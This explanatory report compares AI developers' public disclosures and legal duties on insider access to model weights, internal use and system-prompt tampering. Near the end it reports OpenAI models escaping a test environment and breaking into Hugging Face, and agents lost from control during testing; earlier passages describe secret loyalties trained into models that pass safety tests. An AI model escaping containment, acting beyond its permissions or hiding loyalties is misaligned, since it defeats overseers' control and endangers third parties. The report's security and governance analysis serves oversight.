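# What Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese AI developers disclose about insider access to their models

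## What insider access to an AI model is, and what a developer could say about it

Insider access to an AI model is the power people have over it through a job or contract with the company that builds or hosts it. Insiders may be able to copy the model, run versions that the public never sees, or change how it behaves for everyone else. Every developer has insiders, because training and serving a model require them. Developers differ considerably in what they disclose about who these people are and what restrains them.

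Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is best known in AI for its Llama models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and also rent out data centres that run other developers' models. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a hosting company. Each of the four American companies publishes a safety framework, a policy that covers the severe risks from its most capable models and how it secures those models.

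An insider can cause harm without meaning to. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers damage that people do with their authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly".

An engineer who leaves a copy of a model on an unprotected server therefore counts, as does a thief. In a study of how to prevent model theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) likewise attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent.

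### Four kinds of access

The simplest kind of insider access is weight access. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and weight access is the ability to read, copy or alter the files that hold them. Someone who takes a copy has the model permanently, without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND points out that the thief then needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. In 2024 it put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, can also be worth stealing. Employees who start out loyal can be drawn into theft too. RAND describes recruiters who hide their identity and tailor their story to the employee, for example by telling someone who thinks AI is moving too fast about a scheme to slow it down.

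Many more people can run a model than can copy it. Companies often start using a model internally months before its release, with fewer safeguards. Some staff also work with helpful-only models, which are versions not trained to refuse harmful requests and are usually kept for testing. An employee with such a model can get help that no customer could, and if nobody logs the conversations, this use stays hidden. Staff can also accidentally give outsiders access by leaking an API key, a secret string that lets software use a model over the network as the key's owner.

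An insider can tamper with a deployed model without stealing anything. An engineer can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, which changes the model's answers to all its users without retraining it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, alters the weights themselves and is harder to spot from outside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that technical staff routinely fine-tune models in ordinary research, and that any such process could produce a model that breaks the developer's own rules for it.

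When a model runs in a rented data centre, some of the people who administer the machines work for the cloud company. Their ability to reach what customers store or run there is called operator access. It could in principle lead to theft or tampering, depending on how the host has built its systems. People disagree about whether these staff count as insiders. A contributor to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum discussion of the AI developer Anthropic, thought it a big stretch to read "insiders" in that company's policy as including Amazon's or Google's cloud staff. In this report, "insiders" includes cloud staff and contractors, but a developer's promise about "insiders" may not cover them.

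### Why internal use matters

Security writing mostly concerns theft, but covert use and tampering matter more to people who worry that a few insiders could gain power over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues argue that this could happen. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom will refuse or reveal the plan. AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could do their work instead. The company that developed such AI would have it before anyone else, and the public might never get access to its most dangerous abilities. Executives could demand to use it without monitoring, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. They could also have it train a "secret loyalty" into later models, which would pass safety tests while serving one person.

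Davidson and colleagues' argument assumes that AI becomes far more capable than it was when they wrote, and that a few people have it to themselves for long enough. Anthropic limited Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to its own staff, a small set of customers and partners doing defensive work, which is the sort of restricted access they describe. But *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* predicts that rivals will catch up soon, because AI has always spread fast. Davidson and colleagues had already argued that once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could be an enormous gap. Even if rivals do catch up soon, insiders will have a model that nobody else has for some period, and the company's internal controls will be the main safeguard during that time.

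Davidson and colleagues want developers to log internal use, review the logs alongside each user's duties, and require several people to approve access to models without guardrails. They concede that reviewing logs after the fact helps mainly when an abuser needs many harmful answers rather than one. They also think modest obstacles would stop opportunists, who might consider seizing power only if an unrestricted model suggested it.

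### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for assessing controls on weight access is RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND drew up after interviewing security specialists and AI company staff. RAND defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and each level adds to the controls of the one below.

| Level | Attackers | Main controls on insiders |
|---|---|---|
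| SL1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant groups of staff only; a log of which account reached the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Fuller logs, but insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Caps on headcount, approval by a second person, repeated staff screening |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Closer staff monitoring; a waiting period before changes to the code guarding the weights |
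| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters; weights on an isolated network or in specialised tamperproof hardware |

The most important step here is from SL2 to SL3. At SL2 the whole development team may have access, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3 even authorised users cannot read the weights directly in ordinary work. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

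RAND suggests limiting each researcher to one gigabyte a month through the restricted channel. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months to take a one-terabyte model. Because compressed or partial copies can still work, RAND advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, which cuts the time to about eight years. Several researchers working together would need less time.

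The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, those companies should have counts of people with access that can be compared with RAND's caps, whether or not they publish them.

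However, an outsider can learn little about tampering from a security level. RAND's study covered theft but not the integrity of models, so its scale does not cover who may rewrite a system prompt.

### Eight questions for a disclosure

The kinds of access and the controls on them suggest eight questions to put to anything a developer publishes:

1. Who can read the weights, and how many people is that? Least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access the job needs, means little without a number.
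2. Does a sensitive action need a second person's approval? The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body, recommends this two-person rule against both malice and carelessness.
3. Does the developer log access to the weights?
4. Does it log internal use of its models, and does anyone review the logs?
5. Who may use helpful-only models?
6. What can the staff of a cloud host reach?
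7. Who can grant exceptions? A rule that the chief executive can waive alone does not restrain the chief executive.
8. Does an outsider check any of this?

A developer could write that "access is role-based and monitored". Role-based access means that permissions depend on job category, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists it as one basic protection for weights, along with encryption and storage on secure servers. Some employees presumably cannot read the weights, but it is unclear how many can, because a role such as "research engineer" could cover ten people or two thousand. "Monitored" could mean that every file opened is recorded, or just that large downloads trigger an alarm. The sentence also doesn't specify what the access is to. If it means access to the weights, the sentence doesn't cover internal use, second approvals, helpful-only models, host staff, exceptions or outside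 checks. A company at SL1 could truthfully write it, because that level already includes predefined roles and an access log.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet disclosure laws in California and the European Union, is more informative. OpenAI lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its controls on unreleased weights, screens contractors as well as employees, and has outside auditors assess its security. It does not say which actions need more than one approver or how many people have access, and the framework's security section does not mention helpful-only models.

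Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is stronger on internal use. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. On exceptions, the policy recommends that the industry adopt controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass for AI able to automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

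### Reasons for saying little

A developer can have good reasons to leave some of these questions unanswered. RAND accepts that companies have security information they cannot responsibly share, and at SL4 it wants them to treat details of how they protect the weights as sensitive even internally. Some defences, such as decoy copies of the weights that set off an alarm when opened, work only if insiders do not know about them. Attackers could use a list of the people who can copy a model to choose whom to bribe or threaten. Anthropic also cites legal obligations, trade secrets and employees' privacy as grounds for redacting its risk reports.

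These reasons apply more strongly to some of the eight questions than to others. Names, network layouts and alarm thresholds would plainly help an attacker. Knowing that copying needs two approvals would help much less, although someone trying to recruit insiders would learn that they need two people. Announcing that logs exist may even improve security. RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their dealings with the weights, because knowing this deters them. An approximate headcount probably falls in between. The case for secrecy also depends on there being a secret worth stealing, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has already released to everyone.

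Outside reviewers can check sensitive controls without the developer making them public. Anthropic has committed to giving at least one external reviewer a nearly complete risk report whenever the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. The reviewer then comments publicly on the analysis and on whether the redactions were reasonable. If a developer publishes neither its controls nor an outsider's assessment of them, readers cannot tell whether it is keeping its controls secret or has none.

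## What pledges and laws require developers to publish about insiders

Developers publish much of their information about insiders because a government asked for it. Six texts are relevant to the four American companies: the White House commitments of July 2023, a British request for company policies later that year, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the European Union's 2025 code of practice, a California state law, and a New York state law.

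Some of these pledges and laws require developers to have controls, and others require developers to describe them. If 500 researchers at a company could download the weights of its best model, the company would breach a strict rule about who may have access, but it could satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing that fact. A company with excellent controls would still break a disclosure rule if it didn't describe them.

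| Text | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Who gets the answer on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Nobody |
| UK request, 2023 | Published a policy | Published a policy | Published a policy | No policy | The public |
| Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | The public, with gaps |
| EU code, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed the safety and security chapter | The regulator; the public gets a summary at most |
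| California, in force 2026 | If large enough | If large enough | If large enough | If large enough | The public; the state alone for internal-use summaries |
| New York, in force 2027 | If large enough | If large enough | If large enough | If large enough | As in California |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, though another Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed in Seoul.

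### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments are the most concrete of the early texts on insiders. Seven companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. The promise covered only models more powerful than those on the market in mid-2023, and it set no rules for internal use. The companies also agreed to publish reports on the abilities, limitations and safety tests of major new models, but a signatory could keep its promise on insiders without publishing anything about it.

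Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under nine headings. One heading was security controls, including how they secured model weights. The government's accompanying guide described good practice but made none of it compulsory, so each company could decide how long and detailed its answers would be.

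Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They repeated the White House promise to invest in safeguards against insider threats to unreleased weights, and agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to explain how the company would keep severe risks within limits it set for itself, and the commitments gave strong security for unreleased weights as an example of how to do this. Insider threats appear in a separate list of good practices, so a framework could discuss security without mentioning insiders.

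Signatories could also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They were to share those details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". No institution was responsible for judging the results, so a company that published a vague framework, or none at all, risked little more than embarrassment.

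### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable general-purpose models against theft and attack. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice. The code's drafters say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide would fall under its strictest part.

That part is the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It has the most detailed insider measures of the six texts. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and insiders must be among them. The definition of insider threats is broad. It names senior management, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. It also covers accidental leaks and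 AI models that try to copy themselves out. For unreleased weights, the measures include:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy, with alerts if someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- explicit authorisation for each person and program with access, which the company rechecks at least every six months
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, such as one that restricts how much data comes out
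- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter the weights, or might reasonably gain that ability
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and periodic integrity tests of staff.

These resemble RAND's SL3 controls but are looser. RAND caps the number of people with each type of access, while Samwald and colleagues require a limit but let the company set it. Their list has no two-person rule. A signatory can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if it justifies the choice to the regulator. Models weaker than one that anyone can already download are exempt from all the security measures.

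The chapter is weaker on internal use. Signatories must assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, including versions with few or no safeguards. They must give the regulator a model's system prompt and explain how they have used the model, for example to develop other models. But no measure requires them to log what staff ask a helpful-only model, or restricts who may edit the system prompt.

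Most of this information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office receives the company's unredacted framework and a report on each model. The report must describe every security measure and how far the measures match outside standards, with RAND's study as the named example. Only national security laws can justify redactions in the report. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can omit from the summaries anything that would weaken security or expose sensitive commercial information.

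If Microsoft, Amazon or xAI publishes a document with little detail, that is therefore weak evidence about what the company has told the EU's AI Office. If their models qualify, the office may already know the answers to several of the eight questions in the previous section, but confidentiality rules would stop it from sharing them.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code because it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, which lists the signatories, says xAI must also show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules it did not sign up to. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. Outsiders can compare Microsoft's public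 text with a known list of measures, but they have no such list for Meta because nobody outside the company knows which alternative measures it relies on.

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act, it can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company risks that fine if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The regulator can therefore punish vague answers to its requests, but this rule does not require companies to make their public summaries any fuller.

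### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, mainly requires developers to describe their practices. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main requirements apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily exceed the revenue threshold. Outsiders have more trouble telling whether a developer meets the computing threshold, because companies seldom publish how much computing they use in training.

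A developer above both thresholds must publish a framework that covers ten topics. One is its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Another is how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for either and doesn't require background checks, a limit on how many people have access, or a second approver.

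The duty on internal use also covers only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. An executive who secretly used an unrestricted model to outmanoeuvre political opponents would probably fall outside that definition, because a human would be directing the model throughout. An engineer who rewrote a system prompt to slant a chatbot's answers would probably fall outside it too. Davidson and colleagues worry about both this kind of covert use and this kind of tampering.

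Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require a similar report on internal use.

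New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this, but one difference in wording could matter. California's law requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text of the Act requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A sentence such as "access is role-based and monitored" arguably describes an approach, but it doesn't seem detailed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new state office can make rules under the Act, so that office might settle how much detail is enough. Privately held developers will also have to file a list of everyone who owns 5% or more.

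### Why the state laws may encourage vagueness

California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. Only the state's attorney general can sue. These penalties are small for the largest companies. Meta, for example, took in about $165 billion in 2024.

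A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so its published commitments are enforceable and therefore better evidence than voluntary pledges. But this also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the commitments general. A company that writes that it "restricts access appropriately" will rarely be in breach, while one that requires two named executives to approve every copy of the weights commits a violation the first time someone makes a copy without both approvals.

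The redaction rules also give companies a reason to leave detail out of their frameworks. A company that redacts part of its framework must describe what kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years, but it has none of these duties for detail it never wrote down. An attorney general could still argue that a framework is too vague to count as a description, and New York's wording would make that argument easier.

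Employees may be the most likely source of evidence that a developer's statement is false. California protects employees who report a violation of the law if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company does not have to share a report with an executive accused in it. Most people who can copy weights or edit system prompts probably don't assess or manage such risks as part of their job, so this protection may not cover them, but California's general whistleblower law still does.

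Under both state laws, unauthorised access to weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee left with a complete copy, the company would not have to report it on that ground unless someone was hurt as a result. The EU code is much stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights. A federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) would drop the injury requirement. So would another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

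### Enforcement in late 2026

New York cannot yet enforce its law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state had opened registration for large developers. Registration should show the regulator which of the four companies consider themselves covered by the law.

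In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing.

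California sued OpenAI anyway in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

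The case concerns AI agents rather than human insiders, and the court has not ruled. If California wins, other developers will have to consider more than SB 53 when they describe their controls. A false statement about who can access the weights could count as an unfair business practice, even in a document that no law required. The White House and Seoul promises might then gain some legal force, at least against companies that sell to Californians.

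### How a rule's wording ends up in a framework

The EU code calls for background checks on "employees and contractors" with access to unreleased weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers both groups in its screening. OpenAI may have screened contractors for years before the code existed, but the framework's wording isn't evidence either way, because a company that wanted to comply would have written the same thing in both cases.

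Companies can start from a template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published it for an imaginary developer, with a key showing which passages come from the EU code and which from SB 53. One version commits the developer to insider threat mitigations and "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights", wording that any developer could adopt unchanged. METR warns that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

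Following a rule's wording shows that a company knows about the rule, and in California the company risks a penalty if its statement is false. Details that no rule requires are better evidence of actual practice. For example, OpenAI committed to multi-party approval, though neither the EU code's security measures nor the two state laws require it.

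## What Microsoft and Amazon say in their frameworks

Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety framework in February 2025, as they had promised in Seoul. Amazon's is the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Microsoft revised its framework a year later, and the current version is the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is separate from OpenAI's framework of the same name.

The two companies approach security differently. Microsoft adds controls as a model's risk rating rises, and covers security in about a page. Amazon mostly describes controls that it already applies across the company, and its Appendix A on these runs to about three pages. This is what the two frameworks contain on each of the eight questions:

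| Question | Microsoft (2026) | Amazon (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | For high-risk models, mainly core research, safety and security teams; no number | Members of the right permission group; no number |
| Second approver? | Nothing | For all code changes and for unnamed "more sensitive operations" |
| Logs of access to weights? | "Enhanced logging" on workstations, expected for critical-risk models | Network logs, and monitoring of access to "sensitive resources" |
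| Logs of internal use? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Helpful-only models? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud staff? | Nothing specific | Hardware and services designed to keep operators out |
| Exceptions? | Nothing on access rules | Checks and logs for emergency access by cloud operators; nothing on weights |
| Outside checks? | Outside attack tests "where appropriate"; general security certificates | An outside review of some cloud hardware |

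### Microsoft's controls depend on a risk rating

Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier-level abilities, testers look for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. The security controls depend on the rating a model gets before Microsoft adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. That makes sense because someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

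Every model that goes through these tests gets "robust baseline security protection", which Microsoft does not describe. At the high level, Microsoft aims to stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. It gives examples of what this requires:

- encrypted weights, behind several layers of defence
- well-kept access lists, and limits on access to the most capable models' weights "other than for core research and for safety and security teams"
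- simulated attempts to steal the weights, with outside testers where appropriate.

The limit on access matters most for insiders, but it restricts everyone except the groups most likely to want the weights. Microsoft doesn't define "core research" or say how many people do it, so readers can't compare the size of the exempt groups with RAND's caps for SL3.

Microsoft says that security practices for critical-risk models still need work and that its requirements "will likely include" two more controls, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging and physical bandwidth limits. The bandwidth limits would cap how fast data can leave the machines or networks that hold the weights. RAND calls for a limit on outgoing data from SL3 onwards. Microsoft therefore expects to introduce one of the main defences against insider theft a level later than RAND would, and it hasn't firmly committed to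 the limit even at that level.

The 2026 revision changed almost none of this. According to Microsoft's change log, the update followed the EU code and the California and New York laws. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, but it has not yet published thresholds for either, so readers cannot tell what would lead to a high rating. It now plans to discuss improvements to the framework at least once a year, instead of every six months as it promised in the February 2025 version. In that version, it also promised to repeat the detailed danger tests at least every six months, but it now requires a repeat only when a deployed model's risks change materially.

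In the security section, Microsoft removed a duplicate paragraph and changed a few words. The examples of controls at the high and critical levels are otherwise the same. So the new laws led Microsoft to change which models it tests and which dangers it tests them for, but not its public account of who can access the weights.

### Whether Microsoft has rated any model high

If Microsoft has never rated a model high, its limits on access to weights don't yet apply to any model. Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, while protecting commercially sensitive information and details that could create security risks. However, its model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, don't always include a rating.

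Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* covers a reasoning model from June 2026. The card has no risk rating or security section, and it refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. The model's page in Microsoft's online catalogue, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), doesn't give a rating either. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* promises customers "enterprise-grade security and compliance" in the service they buy, but doesn't say which employees can copy the model.

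Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a model that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities. Microsoft restricts the model to selected customers it has reviewed, and it tested the model on an isolated network with strict controls on moving data. But the card includes no rating under Microsoft's framework and no information on which staff can access the weights.

The test results suggest that both models might fall below the high level. A model can reach high risk on autonomy by completing the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert, or by completing several days' worth of general work on its own. Microsoft (2026) reported that MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. That seems well short of the vast majority, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can do days of general work on its own.

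For cyberattacks, a model reaches the high level if it meaningfully helps a fairly unskilled attacker mount highly disruptive attacks. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. But replacing 80% of the models in MDASH, Microsoft's system of several models working together, with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash raised the system's score on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis, from 88.4% to 95.95%. Under Microsoft's framework, testers should try setups with several agents, so the model's poor results when tested alone may understate the danger. The card also reports that an independent assessor made no "critical-severity findings", but that isn't a rating under the framework and wouldn't rule out a high one.

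Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* says the company applies some of its most rigorous risk measures to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash may therefore get extra protection whatever its rating. But if Microsoft hasn't rated any model high, the only security its framework guarantees is a baseline it doesn't describe.

### What Amazon's controls cover

Amazon describes its main access controls as current practice for the models it develops, and they apply without waiting for a risk rating. Only a few of them specifically mention "model data", which presumably includes weights, although Amazon doesn't define the term.

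Engineers and data scientists at Amazon must belong to the right Critical Permission Group, an access list for sensitive systems, to access a model's systems or data. They must also use a company-managed computer and log in with a hardware token, a physical device that proves who they are. Amazon says it audits the access lists regularly to keep them as short as possible.

The token and the managed computer mainly stop outsiders who have stolen a password. They do little against an employee with legitimate access, who has both. The permission group is the main limit on insiders, but Amazon doesn't say how many people belong to one or who approves new members.

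Amazon also encrypts model data and checkpoints, including any "local, temporary copies" that staff use for experiments and testing. Encryption protects a copy if the disk is lost, but not from someone authorised to decrypt it. The mention of local copies implies that some staff can make them. Amazon doesn't say who approves the copies, how long staff may keep them, or whether the company records where they are, which the EU code calls for.

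Amazon does extra logging of network activity, such as which machines exchanged data, in the accounts where it develops frontier models. Investigators could use these logs to detect a terabyte of data being transferred out of the company, but not to see what a researcher asked a model to do.

Most of Appendix A concerns Amazon as a whole, and several of its controls are stricter than anything in Microsoft's framework:

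- Amazon checks the background of every employee, as far as local law allows.
- It monitors access to sensitive resources for unusual patterns, and a security team investigates possible risks.
- It separates duties, so engineers don't have privileged access to services they neither build nor operate.
- It requires a second person for every code change and for "more sensitive operations".

These controls probably protect Amazon's models too, but the appendix lacks the details needed to judge how well. Amazon's examples of sensitive resources are code repositories, wiki pages and design documents. Monitoring for unusual access works well for those, because an engineer who suddenly downloads hundreds of design documents stands out. But if a researcher's job involves loading a whole model every day, a theft by that researcher could look like normal work.

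Similarly, Amazon doesn't fully specify what its two-person rule covers. If Amazon stores a model's system prompt with its code, the rule would stop one engineer from secretly rewriting the prompt. But Amazon doesn't say where it keeps system prompts, and the rule on code changes may not cover someone who fine-tunes a model and replaces its weights. Copying the weights ought to count as a sensitive operation, but Amazon doesn't list those operations, so readers can only assume that it does.

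A smaller gap is that Amazon describes background checks as a condition of employment and doesn't mention contractors, whom the EU code includes. The appendix also covers Nitro at length. This hardware is designed to keep Amazon's own operators out of its cloud machines, which matters especially for the models Amazon hosts for partners.

Microsoft names the controls it expects to add as models become more dangerous, but Amazon is vaguer. If a model crosses one of its danger thresholds, Amazon promises security measures to protect both the weights and the guardrails, meaning the safeguards that limit what the model will do. Protecting the guardrails is useful because someone who can disable them may not need to steal the weights. But Amazon doesn't specify the measures, saying only that more advanced security approaches are in development.

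Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least annually and update it as necessary. No later public version appears to exist, though Amazon could have reviewed the text and decided not to change it. The text therefore predates both the EU code and the California law.

### What they told Britain and the OECD

Both companies have also answered questions about security, first from the British government in 2023 and then through the Hiroshima reporting scheme. The scheme is a voluntary questionnaire from the G7 and the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both companies received the same questions each time, so their answers are easier to compare than their frameworks.

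In its British submission, Microsoft (2023) said that it encrypted model weights "where applicable", applied stricter controls to highly capable models, and monitored for insider threats. Much of the submission was about OpenAI, whose models Microsoft relied on, so it contained less about access to Microsoft's own models than its length suggests. Microsoft asked people to read the two companies' submissions together, and described a joint board that reviewed frontier models before release.

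Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had one sentence specifically about protecting weights, which said that those of its Titan models were "protected by our logical and physical security". The rest covered general practice, including the two-person rule for code. Amazon also said that former law enforcement personnel investigate evidence of misbehaviour by insiders, a detail missing from its later framework.

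The Hiroshima questionnaire asks how a company limits access to unreleased weights and whether it has an insider threat detection programme. Microsoft's best answer on insiders is in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which names the team responsible, the Digital Security and Resilience Insider Threat Team. Microsoft says it follows least privilege and uses just-in-time access, which gives people permissions only when they need them. It separates the systems staff use to develop software from those that serve customers. When its security testers simulate an attack, they assume the attacker already has an insider's access.

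Microsoft also told the OECD that it encrypts model weights, without adding "where applicable" or tying encryption to a high rating. Someone reading only the framework could conclude that Microsoft leaves the weights of medium-risk models unencrypted, which is probably wrong. The framework can understate what Microsoft does, because controls listed at the high level may already apply to all its models.

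Microsoft describes just-in-time access in its answers to the OECD, not in its framework, so the company could probably stop the practice quietly without breaking California's rule that developers must follow their frameworks.

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) adds nothing on insiders. Amazon answered the questionnaire's five security questions with a short general statement and referred readers to its framework and Appendix A. That is reasonable for some of the questions, since the appendix is more detailed than most companies' answers would be. But Amazon does not say whether its monitoring amounts to an insider threat programme. In November 2025, the report still linked to the February framework.

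The companies also have some influence over the questions. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Microsoft said it had contributed to an informal task force behind version 2.0 of the questionnaire.

### Internal use is the main gap

Microsoft's framework contains little about insiders, though the company's answers to the OECD add some detail. Amazon's framework is more substantial, with an appendix that covers permission groups, hardware tokens, background checks and code review, although much of it was written with online services in mind. Both frameworks contain almost nothing about internal use.

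Neither company says which employees may run an unreleased model, whether the company logs their conversations, or whether anyone reviews the logs. Microsoft monitors customers for abuse under its product terms, but its framework doesn't mention equivalent monitoring of staff.

Amazon's main promise is not to deploy a model publicly without safeguards if it crosses a danger threshold. One threshold is AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Such a model would be extremely valuable inside Amazon, which could use it for months without deploying it publicly. Evaluators would have to report the result to the senior vice president in charge of the development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, but the framework wouldn't stop these people, or anyone they chose, from using the model.

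Microsoft does somewhat better here. It begins testing while a model is still in training, and it promises to pause development as well as deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. That could stop work on a dangerous model before anyone outside the company has seen it. But a pause in development doesn't determine who may use the model that already exists, and most models will never trigger one.

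Microsoft's revised 2026 framework has no passage on internal use, although Microsoft gives California's law, which includes a duty on internal use, as one reason for the revision. This timing makes the omission more surprising than Amazon's. Perhaps Microsoft hasn't trained a model large enough for the duty to apply, or has covered internal use in another document.

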